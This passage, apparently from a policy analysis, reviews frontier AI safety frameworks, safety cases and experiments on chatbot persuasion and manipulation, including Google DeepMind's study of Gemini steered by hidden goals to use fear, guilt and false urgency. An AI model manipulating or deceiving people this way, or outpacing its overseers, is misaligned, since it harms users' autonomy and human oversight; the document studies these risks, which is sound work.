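Google can reply that its other policies cover what the framework leaves out, and there is some evidence for this. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a news report that cites Quartz, describes a team of 90 specialists who assess weapons risks and also study how people use chatbots and how chatbots affect them psychologically. Google's ordinary safety tests can apparently delay a launch too, since the company reports that the results for Gemini 4 Argon "satisfied required launch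 thresholds".

Outsiders have no good way to judge how much protection this provides. Mowshowitz complains that he often could not tell what the results in Argon's safety report meant. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, points out that Google does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. In September 2026 Google planned to move the 90 specialists out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some of them worried about their independence and their access to developers, though Helen King, who leads the team, said its work and access would not change. Google could make its reply much stronger by naming the policy that covers each danger it leaves off the list and saying whether that policy can stop a release.

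Another reply is that safeguards built for listed domains often work against other dangers. Security clearly does, because a thief who cannot steal a model's weights cannot use them for a bioweapon, a fraud or anything else. Monitoring and identity checks for users may also help. Google says that it does not limit its safeguards to models that could pose a severe risk, and that it sometimes applies them before a model reaches a threshold.

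If the safeguards in the calculation above also remove half of the risk from unlisted dangers, the remaining risk falls from 46% to 26%, and unlisted dangers account for 20 of those 26 points. The true benefit probably varies a lot with the safeguard. A filter trained to recognise questions about pathogens, for example, will do nothing against a scheme to manipulate an election. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has sections on how well its misuse safeguards cover cybersecurity and CBRN, but none on how well they cover manipulation, which is on Google's list, so it would be optimistic to assume that they cover unlisted dangers.

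The argument from limited resources is harder to dismiss. Flynn and colleagues say that Google sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous treatment. Such treatment takes time. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of review of one safety case. A company that wanted to give ten more dangers the same scrutiny at every model release would need a much larger staff or much slower releases.

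Whether a longer list is worth this depends on how much the quality of testing falls and how dangerous the omitted domains are. Suppose a company tests five domains and has a 5% chance of missing a dangerous capability in each. If it tests ten domains with the same staff, that chance doubles to 10%. If all ten domains carry one unit of risk each, a company using the short list misses a quarter of a unit in the five domains it tests and all five units in the domains it omits, for a total of 5.25. With the long list, it misses one unit. The short list leads the company to miss less risk only when each omitted domain carries less than about an eighteenth of the risk of a listed one.

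These figures are invented, but they show that a defender of short lists has to believe the omitted dangers are either much smaller than the listed ones or so hard to test for that the extra effort would reveal almost nothing. The latter may well be true of some dangers at present. For the rest, a company could run quick screening tests and save its full assessments for dangers that show up in the screening. Google already does something like this when it uses lightweight tests to decide whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment.

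### What a safety case would have to add

Because Google requires a safety case only at a Critical Capability Level, nobody has to defend in writing the premise that the list of dangerous capabilities is complete when a model is below every threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that in older industries, by contrast, safety engineers begin by defining the system and its setting and identifying the hazards, and the rest of the safety case depends on that work. In frontier AI, it remains unclear which hazards count and who decides.

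Engineers keep a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what they have done about it. They also name a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the risk that remains. An AI developer could do the same for the dangers its safety framework does not list, which would give critics a specific decision to dispute. For example, an entry on mistakes by AI agents with access to critical software could record why the developer set no threshold, which controls apply instead, what kind of incident would make the developer reconsider, and which executive accepted the risk.

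The developer would also have to state its doubts about its own argument, which safety engineers call defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) gives the example of a small drone whose builders claim that the battery holds enough charge to complete the flight. The defeater is "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated." For Google's rule, the obvious defeater is that the model may be able to cause severe harm in a way that falls outside the four domains. The company would have to refute this or assess any remaining doubt, tell the decision-makers about it, and explain why it is acceptable. Google DeepMind did identify defeaters in its Gemini 2.5 Pro case, but Barrett and colleagues found that it had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why it could accept them.

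This doubt is hard to quantify. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a cyber safety case with only seven parts, which were independent and all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer had to be 99.3% confident in each part (0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95). Each new domain adds more parts, which makes the same overall confidence harder to reach. Keeping the list short doesn't solve this, because omitting a danger from the argument doesn't remove the doubt about it. A developer that is 80% confident that its list is complete cannot, on this argument alone, be more than 80% confident that a release is acceptable, however good its tests are.

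*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of more candid practice. Its safety case includes a table of defeaters, some still open. The table marks one of these, that an AI may act faster than its human overseers can respond, as unresolved and high in importance. The paper cautions that an open defeater does not prove the case will fail. The same attitude seems right for completeness, since no developer can prove that it has thought of everything.

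Some of the doubts should come from outside the developer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that without a clear record of how people found and resolved each doubt, a company can game an audit and project false confidence.

Some researchers doubt that more documents would help. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases worsen people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Engineers call the problem "paper safety", where a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. A hazard log full of stock excuses would be an example. To remedy this, Feakins and colleagues propose building the case throughout a model's development, while its designers can still change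 the model in response to a hazard.

A developer can also make its argument depend less on completeness. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was an inability argument, which holds that the model cannot do the harm, so one overlooked path can defeat it. The 2026 case with the published table relies more on control, which means measures that limit what a model can do even if it is capable of harm. Many defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument are less serious for the 2026 case. But these measures do little to stop customers from misusing a model, so a developer arguing for public release would still have to state which kinds of misuse nobody has tested for.

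## How persuasive and manipulative AI systems have proved to be

Researchers can test persuasion more directly than most of the dangers in safety frameworks, because they can have a chatbot argue with someone about an issue such as railway funding and then ask whether the person's view has changed. Several teams have done this since 2024 with tens of thousands of paid participants. The results show fairly clearly how much one conversation can change people's views, but they are much weaker evidence about effects on elections, and weaker still about harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe.

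### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if the evidence stands up to their scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately avoids that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Coercion differs from both persuasion and manipulation because it takes options away.

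*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that offers facts to help you make a good decision about your health with one that uses fear to push you into a bad one. A message that is true but selectively frightening is much harder to classify than either.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether to have an operation on a weakened artery, and someone has secretly instructed the chatbot to talk patients out of it. The chatbot truthfully tells him that one patient in fifty dies from the operation, and it gives an accurate, detailed account of one of the deaths. It leaves out that one in five patients like him will die of the condition without the operation, and he decides not to have it.

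This is persuasion under any definition. The chatbot said nothing false, so whether it also deceived the man depends on whether deception requires a false statement. Akbulut and colleagues define deception in terms of false belief, so by their definition the chatbot deceived him if it was meant to make him think refusing was safer.

The same researchers count an appeal to fear as manipulative when it exaggerates a real danger or invents one. The chatbot gave the correct risk, so it exaggerated only if leaving out the larger risk counts as exaggeration. The EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The message to the patient probably meets that condition, but a similar message about two brands of vitamin would not.

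The message seems manipulative because the missing fact would probably have changed the man's decision. A doctor who frightens a smoker with true stories about lung cancer may be just as selective, but the full facts support the doctor's advice. To tell such cases apart, an evaluator has to know what the person would have decided with full information, which a transcript does not show.

Researchers also separate efficacy, which is whether an attempt at manipulation works, from propensity, which is how often a model makes one. One model might appeal to guilt in every conversation and convince nobody, while another might manipulate people only on request but do it very well. A developer worried about misuse needs to know how well manipulation works when a customer asks for it, but in ordinary conversations the concern is how often the model manipulates people unasked.

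### How researchers measure an effect

To measure how persuasive a chatbot is, researchers randomly assign people either to talk with it or to join a control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably due to the conversation.

Suppose that 1,000 people rate their support for a new railway from 0 to 100. A computer assigns 500 of them to a chatbot that argues for the railway and 500 to one that chats about cooking. Both groups start at an average of 40. Afterwards, the railway group averages 52 and the cooking group 42, so the effect is 10 percentage points. That is how far the argument moved average support, not the share of people who changed sides. If the conversation moved everyone by ten points, someone who began at 45 would now support the railway, but someone who began at 20 would still oppose it.

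A month later, the groups average 46 and 42. Four points remain, or 40% of the original effect.

The researchers may also measure behaviour by offering everyone a petition. If 150 people in the railway group sign it and 100 in the cooking group do, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the effect is again 10 points. Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of signing are 150 to 350 (about 0.43) in the railway group and 100 to 400 (0.25) in the cooking group, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.7. The railway group produced 50% more signatures, but readers can easily misread the odds ratio as a 70% increase.

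The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. If the control group has a chat about cooking, the comparison shows the full effect of the chatbot's arguments, but if it reads a leaflet that makes the case for the railway, the comparison shows only how much more persuasive the chatbot is than the leaflet.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

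The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with the control group. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

The researchers found that training a model with ten times the computing power made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. The later stages of training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average and never more than one.

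The model was most persuasive when told to provide a lot of facts and evidence. This instruction produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from political psychology, such as recasting an argument to fit the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The team also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching that of an earlier version of GPT-4o. Safety frameworks could miss this risk because developers test their own models, while a campaign could build a persuasive chatbot from a small model that anyone can download.

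The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of 466,769 claims from this experiment as accurate, mostly using an AI system whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a system with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of that system's claims would be inaccurate, by their estimate.

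The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive.

### AI against expert persuaders

Early AI systems were, on average, about as persuasive as people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems against people with a talent for persuasion or long experience of it. The preprint, dated June 2026 and since revised, covers four experiments in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each of them discussed one of ten British policies by text, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

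| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after it. (The table's figure of 4.6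 comes from pooling the experiments.)

The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly a debater's pace and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limits also reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from the amount of information it can produce, and there is little sign that it understood people better than the debaters did.

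This makes the results hard to classify. In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds. This could count as rational persuasion, since the AI offers evidence and the person weighs it, but nobody can check claims at that rate, and participants were bad at spotting false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. As with the patient, whether the AI reasoned with people or overwhelmed them depends on the whole conversation.

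Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, most of them ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The team had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results. The decline is consistent with the 2025 experiment, in which about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

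A lasting shift of two points from 15 minutes of text is unusual, and makes it unlikely that participants were merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it is far from lasting control over a person. Daily conversations might have a larger effect, particularly on someone who relies on a chatbot emotionally, but these experiments did not test that.

### From opinions to actions

Changing what people tell a researcher is easier than getting them to act. Participants in the fourth experiment received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity.

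Claude raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. Claude's effect was more than three times as large, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later.

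For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro urge them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

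The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. In the larger study, supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine every technique. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the attitude changes came mainly from people who did not.

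Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour in the petition studies. However, they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other, and the eight differed by just 7.5 points in how many signatures they produced, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The result is good evidence that a test of attitudes cannot replace a test of behaviour, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of effect are unrelated.

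Signing a petition and giving away part of a £1 bonus are also small commitments, so it is uncertain how far the results extend to voting, large donations or refusing a vaccine.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

The experiments above measure persuasion of any kind, but Akbulut and colleagues tried to isolate manipulation. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health.

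Each participant took part in one of three conditions. In the baseline, people read cards that favoured one side of a choice, such as a risky investment fund over a safe one. Under non-explicit steering, they talked with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one side but was told not to deceive them or invent facts. Under explicit steering, the model was also told to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions.

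The table shows the share of people who switched to the side that the cards or the model promoted, among those who began on the other side. The percentages come from the study's counts and odds ratios.

| Subject | One-sided cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance, the odds of switching were 3.4 times as high under explicit steering as with the cards, and in public policy they were 2.1 times as high. These figures cannot be compared with the percentage-point effects in the other experiments, because the cards were persuasive too. Gemini's effect might well have looked larger if it had been compared with an unrelated chat.

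The model also influenced behaviour. In public policy, about 34% of the people who read the cards agreed to sign a petition for the side they now favoured, compared with 39% under non-explicit steering and 40% under explicit steering. In finance, 52% of the people who read the cards staked a small bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 60% under non-explicit steering and 62% under explicit steering. The charities and funds were fictitious, but participants believed their money was at stake.

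Asking the model to manipulate people made little difference to the results. In public policy conversations, it used manipulative tactics in 8.8% of its responses under non-explicit steering and 30.3% under explicit steering, but the two conditions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or acted. One-sided argument seems to account for most of the effect. Health may be an exception, since explicit steering increased switching there and non-explicit steering did not. But the researchers did not count manipulative tactics in the health conversations, so they could not show that manipulation was the reason.

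Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. This is only a correlation, and the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting.

In conversations with simulated participants, 1.9% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when researchers told it simply to help the participants decide, compared with 22.3% under non-explicit steering and 64.5% under explicit steering. The 1.9% figure is the closest evidence of how often a model manipulates people unasked, because the model still had a hidden goal under non-explicit steering.

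All these rates depend on an AI judge, which was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set made up largely of difficult ones. The study is therefore least reliable where the definition is hardest to apply, as with the true but frightening message about the operation.

The study cannot show whether a model could manipulate people into causing mass casualties. Researchers who test manipulation on real people cannot ethically cause them serious harm, so Akbulut and colleagues deliberately chose outcomes that fell well short of it. A developer that sets a threshold for severe harm therefore has to extrapolate from results about vitamins and petitions to much worse outcomes, and none of these experiments provides a method for doing so.

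### Elections and influence operations

Other experiments took place around real elections. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, before the 2024 American presidential election, chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. About one in 25 American respondents changed how they said they would vote, as did about one in ten in Canada and Poland. A third of the American effect remained a month later.

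Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that a short conversation with a chatbot was roughly four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent presidential elections. But the participants were volunteers who were paid to have the conversation. David Rand, a senior author of the research, also cautions that people may not vote the way they say they will.

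The best reason for scepticism is that most people will not have a conversation with the AI. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Vector Political, a Democratic firm that uses AI agents to text voters before the 2026 midterm elections. By the firm's own count, its more than 3 million texts have led to just over 35,000 conversations, or slightly more than 1%. If each conversation worked as well as in the American experiment, about 1,400 people would change their voting intention. If the change lasted a month for a third of them, that would leave fewer than 500 people.

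Even that may be optimistic, because text conversations can end after a few lines and the people who reply may already support the candidate. Still, a few hundred votes can decide a close local race. The petition studies also suggest that AI may be better at getting existing supporters to act than at converting opponents, which would help a campaign trying to raise turnout. None of these experiments measured whether or how people voted.

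Covert influence operations face similar obstacles. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, some of these operations reportedly use AI to hold conversations with the public, but experiments with paid volunteers cannot measure their success. An operator has to get past platforms' checks for fake accounts and then hold the attention of busy people. The researchers also point out that a message's reach usually varies far more than its persuasiveness. If a crude post shifts the opinions of ten million people by a tenth of a point on average, and an excellent chatbot shifts those of 20,000 people by ten points, the post produces five times as much total change.

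AI could make conversations so cheap that an operator could attempt millions of them, but this would not make strangers more willing to talk. Labeling text as AI-generated may not protect people much, since labels have not been found to make such messages less persuasive.

That obstacle disappears when voters start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It told him it should not try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on behaviour, told NPR that a chatbot may still select information that reinforces the way a voter already leans. Outsiders would find it hard to exploit such conversations, but the company that supplies the chatbot, or anyone able to change its instructions, could use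 them to influence voters.

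## Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added manipulation

For about sixteen months, OpenAI's safety framework barred the company from releasing a model that was too persuasive. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own.

### OpenAI's levels of persuasion

OpenAI (2023) adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked four categories: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI rated a model's persuasiveness by the kind of human persuasion it could replace. Strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of work, such as talking to voters one at a time or producing a polished podcast. A model could supply persuasion up to its rated level at almost no cost.

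| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible impact, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed, or a conversation with a random person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
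| Critical | Able to "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief that "goes against their natural interest" | A powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. If the risk was still Critical, the company had to stop developing the model. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative and expected to refine them.

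The High level would have been very hard to test. A country-wide change agent is presumably someone like the leader of a national movement, whose influence comes from followers and organisation as well as words. Researchers would find it harder to compare a chatbot with a movement than with a debater. In 2026, AI systems out-argued elite debaters and professional canvassers, which puts them above the Medium level, at least in conversation, but doesn't show whether they have reached High. If the 2023 levels were still in force, OpenAI would have to answer that question before each major release.

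### The removal in April 2025

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion in version 2. It said the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It also said many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI did not say which of its five tests persuasion fails, although its mention of severe harm suggests the severity test.

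Instead of a threshold, OpenAI pointed to its limits on political campaigning, its investigations of misuse and its work on recording where content comes from. It also cited a Model Spec rule against using its products to manipulate political views, and its support for bills on content provenance in Florida and California. It promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being, but under version 2 no release depends on the results, even if they show that a model is dangerously persuasive.

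In the same revision, OpenAI removed the threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons but kept them as a Research Category. It did not do this for persuasion. That omission is harder to defend than the removal itself, because persuasion seems to be the sort of hard-to-measure danger that the Research Categories are for.

The 2023 category also included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). Version 2 keeps parts of both but leaves out persuasion of the public. Long-range autonomy includes any social engineering that a model needs to carry out an attack, and undermining safeguards includes deception.

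### Critics and defenders

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought OpenAI was wrong to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, said that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. The experiments mostly report average effects on paid adult volunteers in democracies, so they provide little evidence against her objection.

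Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting close to it. This is a reasonable worry, but the timing doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. The same revision gave AI self-improvement its own category, so OpenAI did not scale back its framework in every area.

An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test for before release and is more "amorphous and ambivalent" than weapons or cyberattacks. Some persuasion is beneficial, and researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories. But OpenAI tracks biological capabilities even though the same knowledge can lead to cures,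 so the difficulty of testing is a better argument than the ambivalence.

Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that society and other teams at the company should deal with persuasion at the Medium level, but he objects to OpenAI's case at the higher levels. He objects most at Critical, which he thinks society could not handle even with advance warning. A model at that level could presumably convince the people who talk to it that it isn't dangerously persuasive, and it might convince other AI systems too. He expects persuaded people to resist any remedy well before models reach Critical.

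### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

In April 2025, Mowshowitz noted that the other developers' frameworks did not cover persuasion. Google DeepMind's framework began to cover it that September, when the company added a Critical Capability Level for manipulation. According to Flynn and colleagues, the new level built on the company's earlier research into how generative AI manipulates people.

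The level requires a likely increase in severe harm, which Google measures against a world without generative AI. A model that could persuade anyone to switch toothpaste brands would not qualify on that basis alone.

Google's manipulation level is narrower than OpenAI's old persuasion category in two ways. OpenAI included fixed content such as articles, while Google's definition covers only effects that arise "over the course of interactions with the model", so large volumes of machine-written propaganda would seem to fall outside it. Google also classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person exploits the model's ability. A model that manipulated people for its own ends would come under misalignment instead.

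Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of a manipulative model, without measures that would greatly slow innovation, because the harm has a "lower velocity" and society may be able to defend against it. The recommended level is still meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, and Google recommends the same level for models at its CBRN and cyber thresholds. It reserves stricter security for models that could speed up AI research.

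OpenAI and Google both expect society to provide much of the defence against manipulation. Google treats this as a reason to limit the burden of its safeguards, while OpenAI treats it as a reason not to set a threshold for manipulation. They differ partly because only OpenAI's framework requires every danger it lists to meet a set of criteria.

Google kept the manipulation level when it revised its framework in April 2026, but warned that research on manipulation is "nascent". A month later, OpenAI used almost the same language in its Frontier Governance Framework. It estimated the severity and probability of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but said it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation.

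### Persuasion against the five tests

OpenAI has not published its verdict on each test, so any account of its reasoning is partly a guess. An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Five million people use a health chatbot during an epidemic. Someone secretly changes its instructions so that it argues against a new vaccine, and 10% of the users, or 500,000 people, turn down a vaccine they would otherwise have taken. The disease later kills 1% of them, about 5,000 people, nearly all of whom the vaccine would have saved.

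| Test | OpenAI's probable reading | A critic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes for influence campaigns, but is doubtful for mass deaths | Passes, because each step is possible with existing products |
| Measurable | Fails, because tests on opinions and petitions do not closely track deaths | Passes, because tests of behaviour are a usable proxy |
| Severe | Fails, because far fewer people would refuse | Passes, because thousands of people die |
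| Net new | Doubtful, because campaigns against vaccines are old | Passes, because nobody could afford millions of individual conversations in 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Fails, because officials would see vaccination fall and respond | Passes, because people who now distrust officials would not listen |

Whether the harm counts as severe depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of users would refuse the vaccine. If only 1% refused, about 500 people would die, which is below OpenAI's threshold of thousands. The petition experiments changed behaviour by more than ten percentage points, but signing a petition is a far smaller step than refusing a vaccine.

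In 2023, OpenAI justified its two highest levels of persuasion risk mainly by the threat to elections and democracy, but under version 2 of its framework, political damage is not in itself severe harm.

A critic can answer that the test concerns what models may become able to do. In April 2025, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cyberattack, but it tracked both. A model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest could persuade a laboratory technician to release a pathogen, which would clearly be a severe harm.

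OpenAI can reasonably reply that a model that helps a novice make biological weapons only has to pass on an ability that experts already have. By contrast, no human has ever been able to convince almost anyone of almost anything, and perhaps no machine will either. The experiments give this reply some support, since larger models were only slightly more persuasive and most of the effect faded, but they did not test long-term daily use.

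### Severity, measurement and responsibility

The main disagreement seems to be about severity, particularly whether AI will ever become much more persuasive than it is now. Anyone who expects it to remain only somewhat better than a skilled debater can reasonably leave persuasion to usage policies. If a model at the Critical level is a real possibility, those policies are inadequate, because the model could persuade the people who enforce them.

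Tests of persuasion rely on proxies, but so do biological tests. Biologists know the stages of making a weapon, however, while nobody has an equally good account of how winning an argument about a petition could lead to thousands of deaths. This is a strong reason not to set a precise threshold for persuasion yet, but it hardly justifies leaving persuasion out of the Research Categories.

The companies and their critics also disagree about who should act. Monitoring after release suits influence campaigns run through OpenAI's products, because their danger depends on how many people they reach, which tests before release can't measure. OpenAI's investigators can do much less once someone steals a model's weights and runs it elsewhere.

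Content provenance has a different weakness, because it would do nothing for the users of the health chatbot, who already know that they are talking to a machine. It does help against a faked video of a politician. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a 2026 post, supports a European code on labelling AI-generated content, and says that people should know whether AI created or edited what they see online.

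Radsch's point about authoritarian states also applies here. A societal remedy requires lawmakers, journalists and officials who want to stop the manipulation. If the government is behind it, perhaps nobody in the country has both the power and the will to respond, so the developer's own restrictions would matter more.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

OpenAI's position would be hard to maintain if a long field trial found that daily conversations with a chatbot led people to make high-stakes decisions, such as refusing treatment or moving their savings, and that the change lasted. It would also be hard to maintain if a real campaign did great damage before OpenAI's investigators noticed it, and that would undermine the case for monitoring too.

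Critics should become less worried if several generations of models were about equally persuasive, or if the effects faded even after months of daily use. OpenAI could also hire outsiders to run mock influence campaigns on its platform, with consenting participants, and publish how many its investigators caught and how quickly. A high catch rate would be good evidence for its approach, though it would not fully reassure Mowshowitz, who is mainly concerned about models that don't exist yet.

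Google would have little reason to keep its manipulation threshold if further research showed no realistic path from manipulation to severe harm. If research instead showed that manipulation could cause severe harm quickly, Google might raise the security level, because one of its two reasons for moderate security is that the harm would come slowly.

To produce most of this evidence, developers would have to test each new model in the same way and publish the results. Under a Research Category, OpenAI would commit to developing such tests and sharing summaries where feasible, without having to hold back any model in the meantime. That would be a sensible compromise even for someone who thinks OpenAI is right about severity.

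### The Model Spec as a substitute

OpenAI now has to rely on its Model Spec for much of the protection that the persuasion threshold once provided. The edition in force when OpenAI removed the threshold included a rule against facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views, as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI also says in its red-line principles that it will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

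Models do not always follow these rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited how well 16 models from six developers followed written rules of behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average, but lower on avoiding political manipulation, one of the rules that OpenAI was offering in place of a threshold. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in the same week that it removed persuasion from its framework. It published no safety report for the release, on the grounds that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Later models may do better.

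Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 revision added principles on human agency, to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. For example, a model that helps someone compare job offers may consider that the person once asked for predictable hours, but it should tell them it is making that assumption and let them correct it.

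In another example, a user who has described themselves as a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should explain what supporters and critics of the decision say, without quietly slanting its answer to please the user. This addresses the worry that chatbots will reinforce voters' existing leanings. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the changes in November, thinks the new document is similar in practice to the old one and notes that the red-line principles are the same.

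The new rules allow one-sided argument when users or developers explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what a person wants to hear. Since one-sided argument seemed to account for most of the effect in Google DeepMind's experiments, a model could follow a ban on manipulation and still be very persuasive on behalf of whoever wrote its instructions.

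### OpenAI's position in late 2026

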